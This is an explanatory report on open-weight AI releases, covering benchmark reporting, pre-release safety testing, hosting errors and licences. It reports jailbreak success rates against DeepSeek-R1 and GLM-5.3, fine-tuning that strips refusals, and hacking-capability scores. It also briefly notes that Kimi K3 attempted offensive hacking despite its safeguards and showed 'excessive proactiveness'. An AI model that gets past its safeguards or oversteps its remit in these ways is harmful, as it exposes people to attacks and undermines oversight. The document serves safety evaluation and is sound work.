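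The ranking of K3 and Fable on Terminal-Bench depends on whose K3 score is used. Moonshot puts K3 slightly ahead, but it took Fable's score of 88.0 from Artificial Analysis, which says it tests all models under identical conditions. In Artificial Analysis's own results, K3 is 3 points behind Fable.

Moonshot copied many of the other rows in its table from two outside testers, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. Those scores are more credible than Moonshot's own runs, but they can't serve as a check on the company because they aren't a second measurement. Artificial Analysis' score for K3 on SciCode, a scientific programming test, rose from 58.7 in July to 59.5 later, so differences of less than a point mean little.

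Developers also choose which tests to report. The Decoder cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that K3 scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test missing from Moonshot's table. Moonshot may have omitted it because Epoch keeps most of the problems private and runs the test itself, rather than to hide a weakness. The card does include CritPt, a physics test on which K3 trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 9 points. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges in *On Kimi K3* that the model does better on benchmarks than in practical use, though this is an impression and not a measurement.

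Scores on overall indexes need the most care because the tests behind them can change. Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57 in July. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro, the better model, got 55 in October. Between those dates, the firm changed the index's tests, including an upgrade to Terminal-Bench 4.0. For this reason, Raschka records the date with each score he collects.

Rerunning the benchmarks is affordable for an organisation, but not for most individuals. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts the cost of running K3 through the whole Artificial Analysis index at $2,437.41. This is the price for a hosted copy, which in July meant Moonshot's own service. Anyone without a large cluster of chips has to rely on a hosting company to load the released files correctly.

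### What Evaluation Cards would record

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common record for results that are scattered across model cards, leaderboards and blogs. Each score would be identified at every level, from the family of tests down to the specific subset and scoring rule. A reader could then see at once that K3's scores of 94.6 and 5.3 on the legal test measure different things.

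The system shows readers four things about a result:

- Whether the record has the settings needed to run the test again. The minimum is the temperature and the maximum output length, plus the harness, plan and limits for tests of agents.
- How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is available.
- Whether the developer or an outside party reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries.
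- Whether scores from different setups or testers differ by more than 5%.

All of the fields are optional. Reuel and colleagues wanted to avoid creating another long form that people leave blank, so their software collects what is already public and marks what is missing. It would show a warning for K3's launch post, because Moonshot gives the temperature and most of the harnesses but no maximum output length.

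Reuel and colleagues applied the scheme to about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one of the minimum settings was missing for 96.5% of the results, and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. In the 181 cases where they could compare different organisations' scores on the same measure, 52% differed by more than the threshold. They acknowledge that the threshold doesn't account for chance, so scores on a small test could differ by more than this even if nobody made a mistake.

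For pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6%. This probably makes developers look worse than they are, because the database draws on leaderboards and automatic converters, which can miss a setting that a company put in a footnote, as Moonshot did with K3's temperature. Publishing a standard settings file with the weights would fix that and take little work, since the developer must already have chosen every setting to run the test. Outsiders would still need the tasks for Kimi Code Bench.

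## What do developers report about safety tests before release?

Developers of open-weight models vary widely in how much they report about safety testing. Some test only whether a model refuses harmful requests, which matters less once anyone can retrain the model. In August 2025, OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by training the model to be dangerous and measuring how dangerous it became. In 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai published figures on their models' hacking ability, but the measured effect of Moonshot's main precaution may depend on the results of two tasks.

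### Why refusal tests are not enough

Anyone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough. Few people could do this to a very large model, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download.

A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore needs to know what the weights can be made to do, and how much that adds to what attackers already have. Let w be the released weights, m a modification that an attacker could afford, C the dangerous capability of the resulting model, and B the best capability available elsewhere:

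added capability = max C(m(w)) − B, taking the maximum over all such m

Worst-case testing estimates how capable an attacker could make the model at harmful tasks. Testers train the model further on those tasks and measure how well it does them. Subtracting the capability attackers already have without the model gives the added capability behind what researchers call marginal risk, the danger a release adds. The full risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well others can defend themselves.

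A pre-release safety test shows only what one team managed to extract from a model, and a better-equipped team might extract more. Tse and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe such tests as giving an upper bound on what attackers could extract. The results also depend on which attacker the testers have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that developers often don't specify the attacker or describe it inconsistently.

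Because developers cannot take back model weights after releasing them, Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones. An ability that a company can tolerate in a model it hosts behind its own filters may be too dangerous to release in an open-weight model.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

To test gpt-oss-120b before release, OpenAI assumed a technically skilled attacker with good training infrastructure, specialist data and a large computing budget. It made two modified versions of the model, one for biology and one for hacking, and kept both private. It rewarded each version for complying with unsafe requests and also trained it to perform better in its field. OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning system, so the hypothetical attacker was roughly as capable as OpenAI.

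OpenAI then asked whether either version reached "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic relevant training to make a known biological or chemical threat. In hacking, it means that a model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version reached High capability.

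The biology results were closer than that verdict suggests:

| Test | Format | Expert or human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Multiple choice | 40% (average) | All models above |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All models between the two |
| Published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Written answer | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | All models below both |
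| Unpublished protocols, 156 questions | Written answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All models below |

The models did better than typical experts on multiple-choice tests and worse on tests that required written answers. OpenAI relies more on the written tests for its verdict, which is reasonable because scientists in a laboratory don't have a list of answers to choose from. But an outside reviewer urged the company to drop the test on published protocols from its criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test. Without it, the verdict would have depended mostly on one new test whose baseline came from 12 scientists.

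In hacking tests, the modified model came within three percentage points of OpenAI's o3 on professional-level puzzles. OpenAI also set up five simulated networks, and no model completed an attack on any of them, even with hints. This is reassuring about 2025's models, but because they all scored zero, the test can't show how close any of them came. OpenAI notes that its puzzle results are probably lower bounds.

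Three outside parties reviewed the method: the evaluator METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. It published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent ones.

OpenAI tested less thoroughly outside biology and hacking. For AI self-improvement, the third danger its framework tracks, it tested only the unmodified models. The card includes no test of whether the models deceive users or pursue goals of their own, although OpenAI says it avoided training directly on the models' written reasoning so that others could monitor it for misbehavior. In refusal tests, gpt-oss performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, but it was worse at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. This weakness matters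 to a business that builds a chatbot on the model, though not to an attacker who can retrain the weights.

### How much did gpt-oss add?

OpenAI estimated the second term, B, only for biology. It first used DeepSeek's R1-0528 as the strongest open model, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally outperformed it. That result alone would have suggested that releasing gpt-oss would advance what open models could do in biology. But in July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI tested both and found them competitive with its modified model, so it concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models' biology capabilities.

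The comparison favored gpt-oss, which makes the conclusion more credible. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss for biology and, on at least one test, let it browse the web, while the rival models had neither advantage. With the same treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less. In a companion research paper, OpenAI's researchers were slightly more cautious and said gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capability of open models.

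Kimi K2 and Qwen3 helped to justify the release of a model whose developer had reported tests for dangerous biological capability, although their own developers had reported none. Moonshot's technical report on K2 covers refusals but not biological capability, and Alibaba's May 2025 report on the Qwen3 family has no section on safety tests.

This is a general problem with marginal risk, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Small increases can add up to a large one that no developer had to defend. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each new model. A developer could also set a fixed limit, as OpenAI did with its High threshold, so that a dangerous model elsewhere is not enough to justify releasing another.

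### DeepSeek-R1's refusals, with and without the filter

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper that contained no dedicated safety evaluation. Peer reviewers at *Nature* asked for more on safety, and the version the journal published in September has a long safety report in its supplementary material. DeepSeek tested R1 with public test sets, 1,120 questions of its own, translations into 50 languages, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. It rated R1's own safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024.

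The jailbreak results show the share of unsafe answers:

| | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's risk control system | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The risk control system is a filter that looks for keywords and then has a second model review the exchange. It is part of DeepSeek's own service. People who download R1 don't get it, but they can build their own with the review instructions DeepSeek published. The first row therefore describes the open-weight release. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to about 30% of the jailbreak prompts, so DeepSeek's overall comparison with that model does not hold for jailbreaks.

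DeepSeek acknowledged that further training could remove R1's protections and that better reasoning could make harmful plans more workable. But it tested only whether R1 would answer harmful requests, not whether the answers would help a real attacker or what a modified R1 could do.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

While training K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix. Maier infers that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That inference fits the general training data better than the reinforcement learning tasks, since practising security tasks is likely to make a model better at them.

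Moonshot removed the security data from both stages before the open release and kept the general coding tasks. It then ran an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model had to get the target program to run code of the model's choosing, and had three attempts at each task. Moonshot also tested a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that it had trained without removing the data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds scores for two other open models:

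| Model | Tasks solved | If the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro checkpoint, data not removed | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Neither Maier nor Constantin gives the number of tasks, but the four percentages narrow it down. Each matches a whole number out of 21, rounded to one decimal place. If the test has fewer than 200 tasks, the total must be a multiple of 21 to fit all four scores.

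The model solved two fewer of the 21 tasks without the data. The standard error on a score of 81% would be about 9 points, as large as the reported effect, and even with 42 tasks the difference would be only four tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's view that the comparison shows the filtering worked. The filtering probably did help a little, because a model that practises something less should be worse at it, but a gap this small could easily be chance.

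Even if the effect is real, it may not slow an attacker much. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, solving 81.0% within three attempts would mean a 43% chance of success per attempt, compared with 54% for the unfiltered checkpoint. An attacker using the released model would need four or five attempts to match the checkpoint's score with three. This is only a rough estimate, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the model may never solve some of them. Still, people who run the weights themselves can try as often as their hardware allows.

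An attacker could also train the model on the security data that Moonshot AI filtered out. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained from the start without dangerous biology were slow to learn it later. But Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training. The unfiltered checkpoint serves as a mild worst-case test, since it shows what the same base model can do with security data included. For a well-resourced attacker, its score of 90.5% is therefore a better estimate than 81.0%, and a team that trained the model specifically for hacking might do better.

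### Does staying behind closed models make a release safe?

Moonshot says it aims not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted by AsiaOne. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open weights help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review, and that capability should spread gradually.

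The delay has some value because software companies could use stronger closed models to find and fix flaws for at least three months before K3.1 Pro arrived. Attackers who already had full use of those closed models would also gain little from a weaker open one.

Most attackers don't have full use of closed models, because the developers block many hacking requests, watch for abuse and can close accounts. When the same skill appears in downloadable weights, attackers who could not get it before now can. A closed model's test score is a poor measure of B because it includes abilities that the developer withholds from most people.

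The best open-weight model is a better baseline, and K3.1 Pro also does well against it by Moonshot's own figures. The released version scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, while the unfiltered checkpoint scored above it. If those figures are right, the release added little to what anyone could already download, at least for this kind of task. This is a stronger defence than the one Moonshot puts first. But if the test has 21 tasks, each of those gaps is a single task, so the order could change on a rerun.

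In October, before the weights were out, Maier objected that outsiders couldn't check the comparison because it rests on an internal benchmark. TechNode confirmed their release on 5 November, so anyone with enough hardware can now run K3.1 Pro on a public hacking test and compare it with other models. But outsiders still can't repeat the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered versions unless Moonshot shares the unfiltered checkpoint, and publishing that would defeat the purpose of the filtering. Moonshot could let a government laboratory or another trusted tester run both versions privately.

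A deeper problem is that the principle sets no fixed limit. As closed models improve, the level of hacking ability that Moonshot considers acceptable rises with them, whether or not defenders have kept up. Tse and colleagues also use the gap to closed models to decide how much testing a release needs, but they propose "red lines" that would stop a release regardless of where the frontier is.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

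Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The company had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the model card, Z.ai wrote that the ability had developed faster than expected, especially in the later steps of an attack. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reproduces the scores:

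| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.3 was only somewhat better than its predecessor at finding flaws but far better at turning them into working attacks. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, released a month earlier, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench. The Decoder's report and Z.ai's card both give 24.4% for GLM-5.2, which suggests that the test conditions were similar. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have raised the best open-weight score by about 22 points. Its release is harder to defend on marginal risk than that of gpt-oss or K3.1 Pro, even though it still trailed the leading closed models at exploiting flaws.

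Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai first had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered broader access through its paid service, and released the weights last. The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Together they found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Z.ai listed these in a public ledger, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

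That work may have done a lot of good, since software makers can fix flaws they know about. But two weeks is a short head start, because security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and many users take longer still to install the fix. The partners had begun before the announcement, so some software makers may have had more time.

Finding thousands of flaws shows that the model is capable, but not that its safeguards work. Z.ai told the Chinese outlet IT Home that it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before publishing the weights (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). A month later, researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and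 has a commercial interest in that finding, but the weights are public, so others can check it.

Z.ai had also limited the most sensitive hacking features to vetted partners. A company can enforce such a limit only on its own service, so the limit largely ended when Z.ai published the weights.

In Concordia AI's risk framework, Tse and colleagues present Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing the right release channel. They say that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but they don't say what the evaluations found or what result would have stopped the release. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delayed weight release on safety grounds before. This sets a useful precedent, though Concordia is not a neutral judge, because it wrote the framework with Z.AI.

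### What Moonshot's earlier documents leave out

For Kimi K2, Moonshot used an automated tool to generate harmful prompts and several kinds of jailbreak, and compared the model's refusals with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. K2 generally did worst when the attack built up gradually over a conversation. The test was small, with as few as three prompts for each combination of topic and attack. It measured refusals but not how much the model could help an attacker.

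Moonshot's model card for K3, a far more capable model, leaves out risks, although according to NIST, government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In the launch post, Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness", a mild form of misalignment, as a known limitation and not as the result of a safety test.

Moonshot reported much more about hacking for K3.1 Pro three months later. But the launch coverage is about hacking, and a model with better general reasoning may also be more useful for biology. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected areas whenever a developer makes a material change to post-training, and the change for K3.1 Pro was very large.

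### What an adequate report would contain

Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It applies to tests of chemical and biological capability, and asks developers to explain six things:

- What threat the test represents, and what score would be a cause for concern.
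- How the developer built and graded the test, including the number of questions and a sample question.
- Which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards, and how hard it tried to get the best performance.
- The results, with a measure of uncertainty.
- How people or other models did on the same test.
- What the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind.

OpenAI's card for gpt-oss includes many of the items on the list. It gives the number of questions in most of the biology tests, describes many of the experts who set the baselines, and compares the results with a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details are too hazardous to publish, but most of the items on the list would not help an attacker.

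The same questions apply to hacking tests. Moonshot could answer the most important ones for K3.1 Pro by publishing the number of tasks, the results of each attempt, and the score at which it would have kept the weights private. None of these figures would reveal how to exploit anything. The per-attempt results would also show whether the filtering had made the model less capable or just less consistent.

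STREAM was not designed specifically for open weights, so developers who publish them should also describe the attacker they have in mind. Zhang proposes six attributes to cover: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI covered several of these for gpt-oss but described the attacker's computing budget only as large. A figure in chip-hours would let readers work out who could afford such an attack, and how soon falling costs would let others afford it.

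## What is known about running the model and its use after release?

Developers publish fairly detailed instructions for running their open-weight models, but they can't make other companies follow those instructions. Companies hosting the same model have produced clearly different results, sometimes because of one wrong setting. Much less is public about how people use the weights, and developers can't see most of that use.

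### What a host has to get right

A company that hosts K3 needs an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and answers requests. Moonshot recommends vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. The engine has to support K3's 4-bit weight format and its reasoning settings. K3 always reasons before it answers, at low, high or max effort, and the default is max.

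The host also needs the right prompt template. A model reads a conversation as one long string of tokens, and the template is a small program that builds this string from the instructions, messages and tool descriptions. It adds special tokens to show where each part begins and who wrote it. The model learned one exact layout in post-training and may behave oddly with any other. Tool calls have a fixed format too. To call a search tool, for example, the model writes the tool's name and the search terms in a set pattern, and the host's software has to recognize the pattern and pass the request on.

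K3's need for its earlier reasoning affects ordinary chats as well as benchmarks. In an example on Moonshot AI's model card, a user asks for three random numbers. K3 lists five in its reasoning and shows the user the first three. The user then asks for the other two. K3 can look them up only if the software sends the earlier reasoning back with the new question. Many chat programs drop that reasoning to save tokens, in which case K3 can only make up two new numbers.

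For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells hosts to drop the reasoning from earlier turns once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it during a series of tool calls. This is nearly the opposite of K3's rule, so a host that treated the two models alike would handle one of them incorrectly. The required format for gpt-oss, harmony, separates the model's output into channels, including "analysis" for reasoning and "final" for the answer. OpenAI added tokens to the tokenizer specifically for this format. Software should read the answer from the final channel only, as *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) did.

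### How a template error broke Kimi K2

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how much these details mattered when an engineer ran a September 2025 version of Kimi K2 on vLLM. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones, while the same model on vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

The biggest problem was that the prompt did not end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, K2 continued the user's text instead of answering. Moonshot's template could add the marker, but vLLM passes only the settings that a template explicitly declares, and Moonshot's did not explicitly declare this one. The engineer also found two smaller errors. When an earlier message was empty, the template inserted a stray piece of code into the prompt. vLLM also discarded otherwise valid tool calls if the format of their identifiers differed slightly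 from the one it required.

After Moonshot corrected its files, valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325, or 76%. In some of the remaining failures, K2 called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with the Enforcer, which blocks tokens that would name an unavailable tool. The service also rewrites badly formatted identifiers before they reach K2. Neither measure came with the weights, so people who downloaded K2 could not expect to match the service's perfect score.

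### What Moonshot's Vendor Verifier found

Moonshot built a public test because users kept reporting that K2 worked worse at some hosts. The results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* come from 15 November 2025. Moonshot sent each host 4,000 requests and checked whether the model called a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service. Let TP be the number of requests where both called a tool, FP where only the host did, and FN where only Moonshot's service did. The agreement score is

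F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

K2's answers vary from run to run. On Moonshot's own service, repeated runs of K2 Thinking, the reasoning version, agreed only 76% of the time on average by this measure. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 73% for K2 Thinking and above 80% for K2 0905, the September version. It also reports the share of tool calls in a valid format.

| Host | K2 Thinking: agreement | K2 Thinking: valid calls | K2 0905: agreement | K2 0905: valid calls |
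|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Acceptable | 100% | Acceptable | 100% |
| DeepInfra | Acceptable | 86.9% | Acceptable | 100% |
| Together | Acceptable | 84.6% | Acceptable | 72.0% |
| NovitaAI | 72.2% | 96.5% | Acceptable | 100% |
| Chutes | 68.1% | 83.1% | Acceptable | 96.7% |

Hosts that did well on one model did not always do well on the other. K2 Thinking called a tool in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests on Chutes, nearly twice as often as on Moonshot's service. K2 0905 had its lowest agreement score, 50.6%, on Nebius, another host, where it called tools about half as often as on Moonshot's service.

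Small error rates add up when an agent makes many calls. If 84.6% of calls are valid, errors are independent and the agent can't retry, it will complete ten calls without an error only 19% of the time. Many agents can retry, so the actual effect is smaller, but retries take time and money.

Moonshot competes with the hosts it scores, which is a reason to treat its scores with caution. But it published the code and half of the requests, so anyone can rerun the test.

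In 2026, Moonshot replaced the test with a broader one, described in Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The company had traced many of the odd scores to wrong sampling settings, so the new test first sends settings that a host should reject. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a host fails if it accepts them. The other five checks cover reading text in images, questions about images, competition mathematics, tool calls and software engineering. Moonshot included mathematics because its long answers reveal memory and quantization errors that don't show up in short ones. The full test takes about 15 hours on 16 H20 chips.

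Moonshot promised a public leaderboard comparing hosts, but its announcement gives scores only for its own service. No host-by-host results for K3 are known.

### Differences that other testers measured

Artificial Analysis found similar variation with gpt-oss-120b. It ran the 30 questions of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, 32 times at each host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that several hosts had a median score of 93.3% (28 questions), while Microsoft's Azure had 80.0% (24). Azure was using an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting and ran every request at medium effort, even when customers had chosen high.

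The cause is often harder to find. In August 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, compared six hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own service. They sent each host 600 short requests based on 12 fixed prompts, and measured how far the mix of answers q was from DeepSeek's probabilities p:

D = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

DeepSeek's own service scored about zero when tested against itself, and the six hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57. If DeepSeek's version gave each of two answers half the time, a host would score 0.12 if it gave one of them 74% of the time, and 0.57 if it gave it about 97% of the time. All six differences were too large to be chance, but the test can't show whether a host changed the weights, the precision or some other setting. Wu and colleagues work for Tencent, whose cloud business competes with several of the hosts.

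These differences showed little connection with scores on science questions, but they may matter more in long tasks. At one host, DigitalOcean, the success rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 82.6% for the tasks that needed the least work from the model to 13.6% for those that needed the most. However, longer tasks are usually harder at any host, and the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison didn't grow steadily with length. Wu and colleagues rightly treat this result as exploratory.

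Testers can also wrongly accuse an honest host. Many hosts add hidden instructions to each prompt, which changes the model's wording even if the weights are correct. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that two established tests based on wording wrongly reported a different model in 67% and 53% of such cases. The paper's own test offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. Its error rate was 7%, though the local models in the study had at most 14 billion parameters.

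Resellers may be less likely to substitute a different model when the advertised one is cheap and open than when it is expensive and closed. *KBF* (2026) tested 42 reseller services and found 12 suspicious, 10 of which claimed to offer Claude, a closed model. Among open-weight models, two of five platforms failed the test for GLM-4.7, while every platform that offered DeepSeek-V3.2 passed.

Quantization by the host is another possible cause. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that outside contributors converted the model to 8 bits with almost no loss, but that one 4-bit format made the small version's attention layers produce invalid numbers. Higher precision can also change results. In *HindsightBench* (2026), a 4-bit copy of a Qwen model matched the 8-bit reference, while a 16-bit copy differed on one measure.

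*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) found that 8-bit and "Turbo" versions of gpt-oss-120b scored about 9 points lower on AIME than versions it classed as full precision. That comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI released most of the weights in a 4-bit format, so a 16-bit copy contains no extra detail.

Customers often can't find out which precision they are getting. Even the operators of the French government's model comparison site can't always tell, as they acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026). The Apertus developers measured speed at five hosts but couldn't compare quality, partly because several hosts don't return the probabilities that most of the developers' benchmarks need.

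### Fixed files and changing services

Anyone can use a hash to check that a downloaded model hasn't changed. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-digit code, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code. Two people whose weight files have the same hash can be confident they have the same weights.

Files other than the weights also affect how a model performs. Moonshot's corrections to K2's template and tokenizer settings made valid tool calls more than four times as common. Someone who wants to repeat a test therefore needs the commit, which identifies the version of the whole repository, and the version of the inference engine. The vLLM article lists the commits after which K2's template works properly.

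Users of a hosted model have no equivalent check. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine developers that sell access to their models and seven hosting companies. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users and is not publicly disclosed. The change may affect the weights, the hidden instructions, a safety filter or the system that decides which model answers a request. Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one the developer tested.

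A model's name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. The name "deepseek-chat" pointed to a series of different models over 19 months, so a program that requested it would have received a different model without any change to its code. DeepSeek announced these releases, so they weren't silent under the study's definition.

Among the hosts, only Together published the numerical precision of each model. Only Replicate identified each version by a hash and kept old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall regard Replicate's system as proof that hosts can offer fixed versions. The system is a big improvement, but customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names, since they can't inspect the files on its servers. Six of the nine developers also restrict benchmarking in their contracts or have clauses against competing products that could cover it. The study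 relied on public documents and one person's scoring, so a missing disclosure doesn't show that a company did anything wrong.

### What the licences allow

Moonshot's licence for K2 was the permissive MIT licence with one extra condition. A company had to display "Kimi K2" in any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The K3 licence, which Moonshot published on Hugging Face, keeps this condition, with the new model's name, and adds a much stricter one for hosts.

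| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Modified MIT | Kimi K3 License | Apache 2.0 |
| Selling access to the model | Allowed | Needs a separate agreement above $20 million in annual revenue | Allowed |
| Displaying the model's name | Large products only | Large products only, with exceptions | Not required |
| Explicit patent licence | No | No | Yes |

A company that sells access to any language model needs Moonshot's agreement before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose if the company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. The threshold covers all their revenue, not just what they earn from K3. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud company exceeds it. The rule doesn't apply to internal use, to companies that only build K3 into features of their own products, or to those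 that pass requests on to another host. Moonshot is asking for up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements, according to a Reuters report cited by Exploring ChatGPT.

The agreements could also improve hosting quality. The licence mentions "certified inference partners" but doesn't explain how a host becomes one. Moonshot could require hosts to pass its Vendor Verifier, which it couldn't do under K2's licence.

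Terms can also depend on where a customer gets the model. Databricks, a data company that hosts Kimi models, forbids customers from using them or their output to build competing models. The K3 licence contains no such ban, so someone who downloads the weights is allowed to use the model for this purpose.

### What use restrictions can achieve

K3's licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't otherwise restrict their conduct. OpenAI attached a similar one-line policy to gpt-oss. Some other licences, such as BLOOM's, list forbidden uses. Such a list gives the developer grounds to sue a company or ask a website to remove a copy, and cautious businesses will follow it. It doesn't stop a criminal who runs the model privately, because the developer won't know about the breach and the criminal has little reason to care about the licence.

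K3's licence terms also apply to modified versions. Anyone who shares a copy or a substantial part of the model must include the licence, and the commercial conditions explicitly cover derivative works, so they still apply to a fine-tuned or quantized K3. But companies that pass the model on can list different terms. NVIDIA's page for K3 lists NVIDIA's own Open Model Agreement and a "Modified MIT" licence, although Moonshot released K3 under neither.

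The K3 licence covers the model's weights, code, configuration files and documentation, but not its answers, and it doesn't forbid training on them. A new model distilled from K3 by training only on its answers would therefore probably be free of the licence's conditions.

### Who uses the weights, and for what

Nobody publishes a full account of who uses an open-weight model, what they use it for, how they modify it and what incidents occur. For the most part nobody could, because developers receive no data from a model running on a private machine. Download counts are a poor substitute because one company may download a model once and serve millions of people, while an automated test may download it hundreds of times. Modified versions are visible only if someone posts them and names the original model.

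Some of the best public data on model use comes from services that route requests between hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzes requests that passed through one such service, AI Ping, in the last quarter of 2025. Five of the 16 model groups shown received 87% of the requests, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together received 32%. Older models such as Qwen2.5-72B stayed in use after their replacements came out. This suggests that many users would be slow to adopt corrected weights if a developer found a safety problem.

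Li and colleagues work for the company behind AI Ping and don't publish the total number of requests. Their sample also excludes everyone who runs a model privately or uses a host directly.

A developer with its own hosted service could report much more. Moonshot handles requests to K3 through its apps and paid service, so it could publish the number of users, broad categories of use, the share of requests it blocked, the accounts it closed for abuse and the incidents it confirmed. It could report these as totals, without exposing anyone's conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic publish occasional reports on how people have misused their hosted models. Moonshot's model card for K3 includes none of this information, and it gives a general support address but no procedure for reporting an incident.

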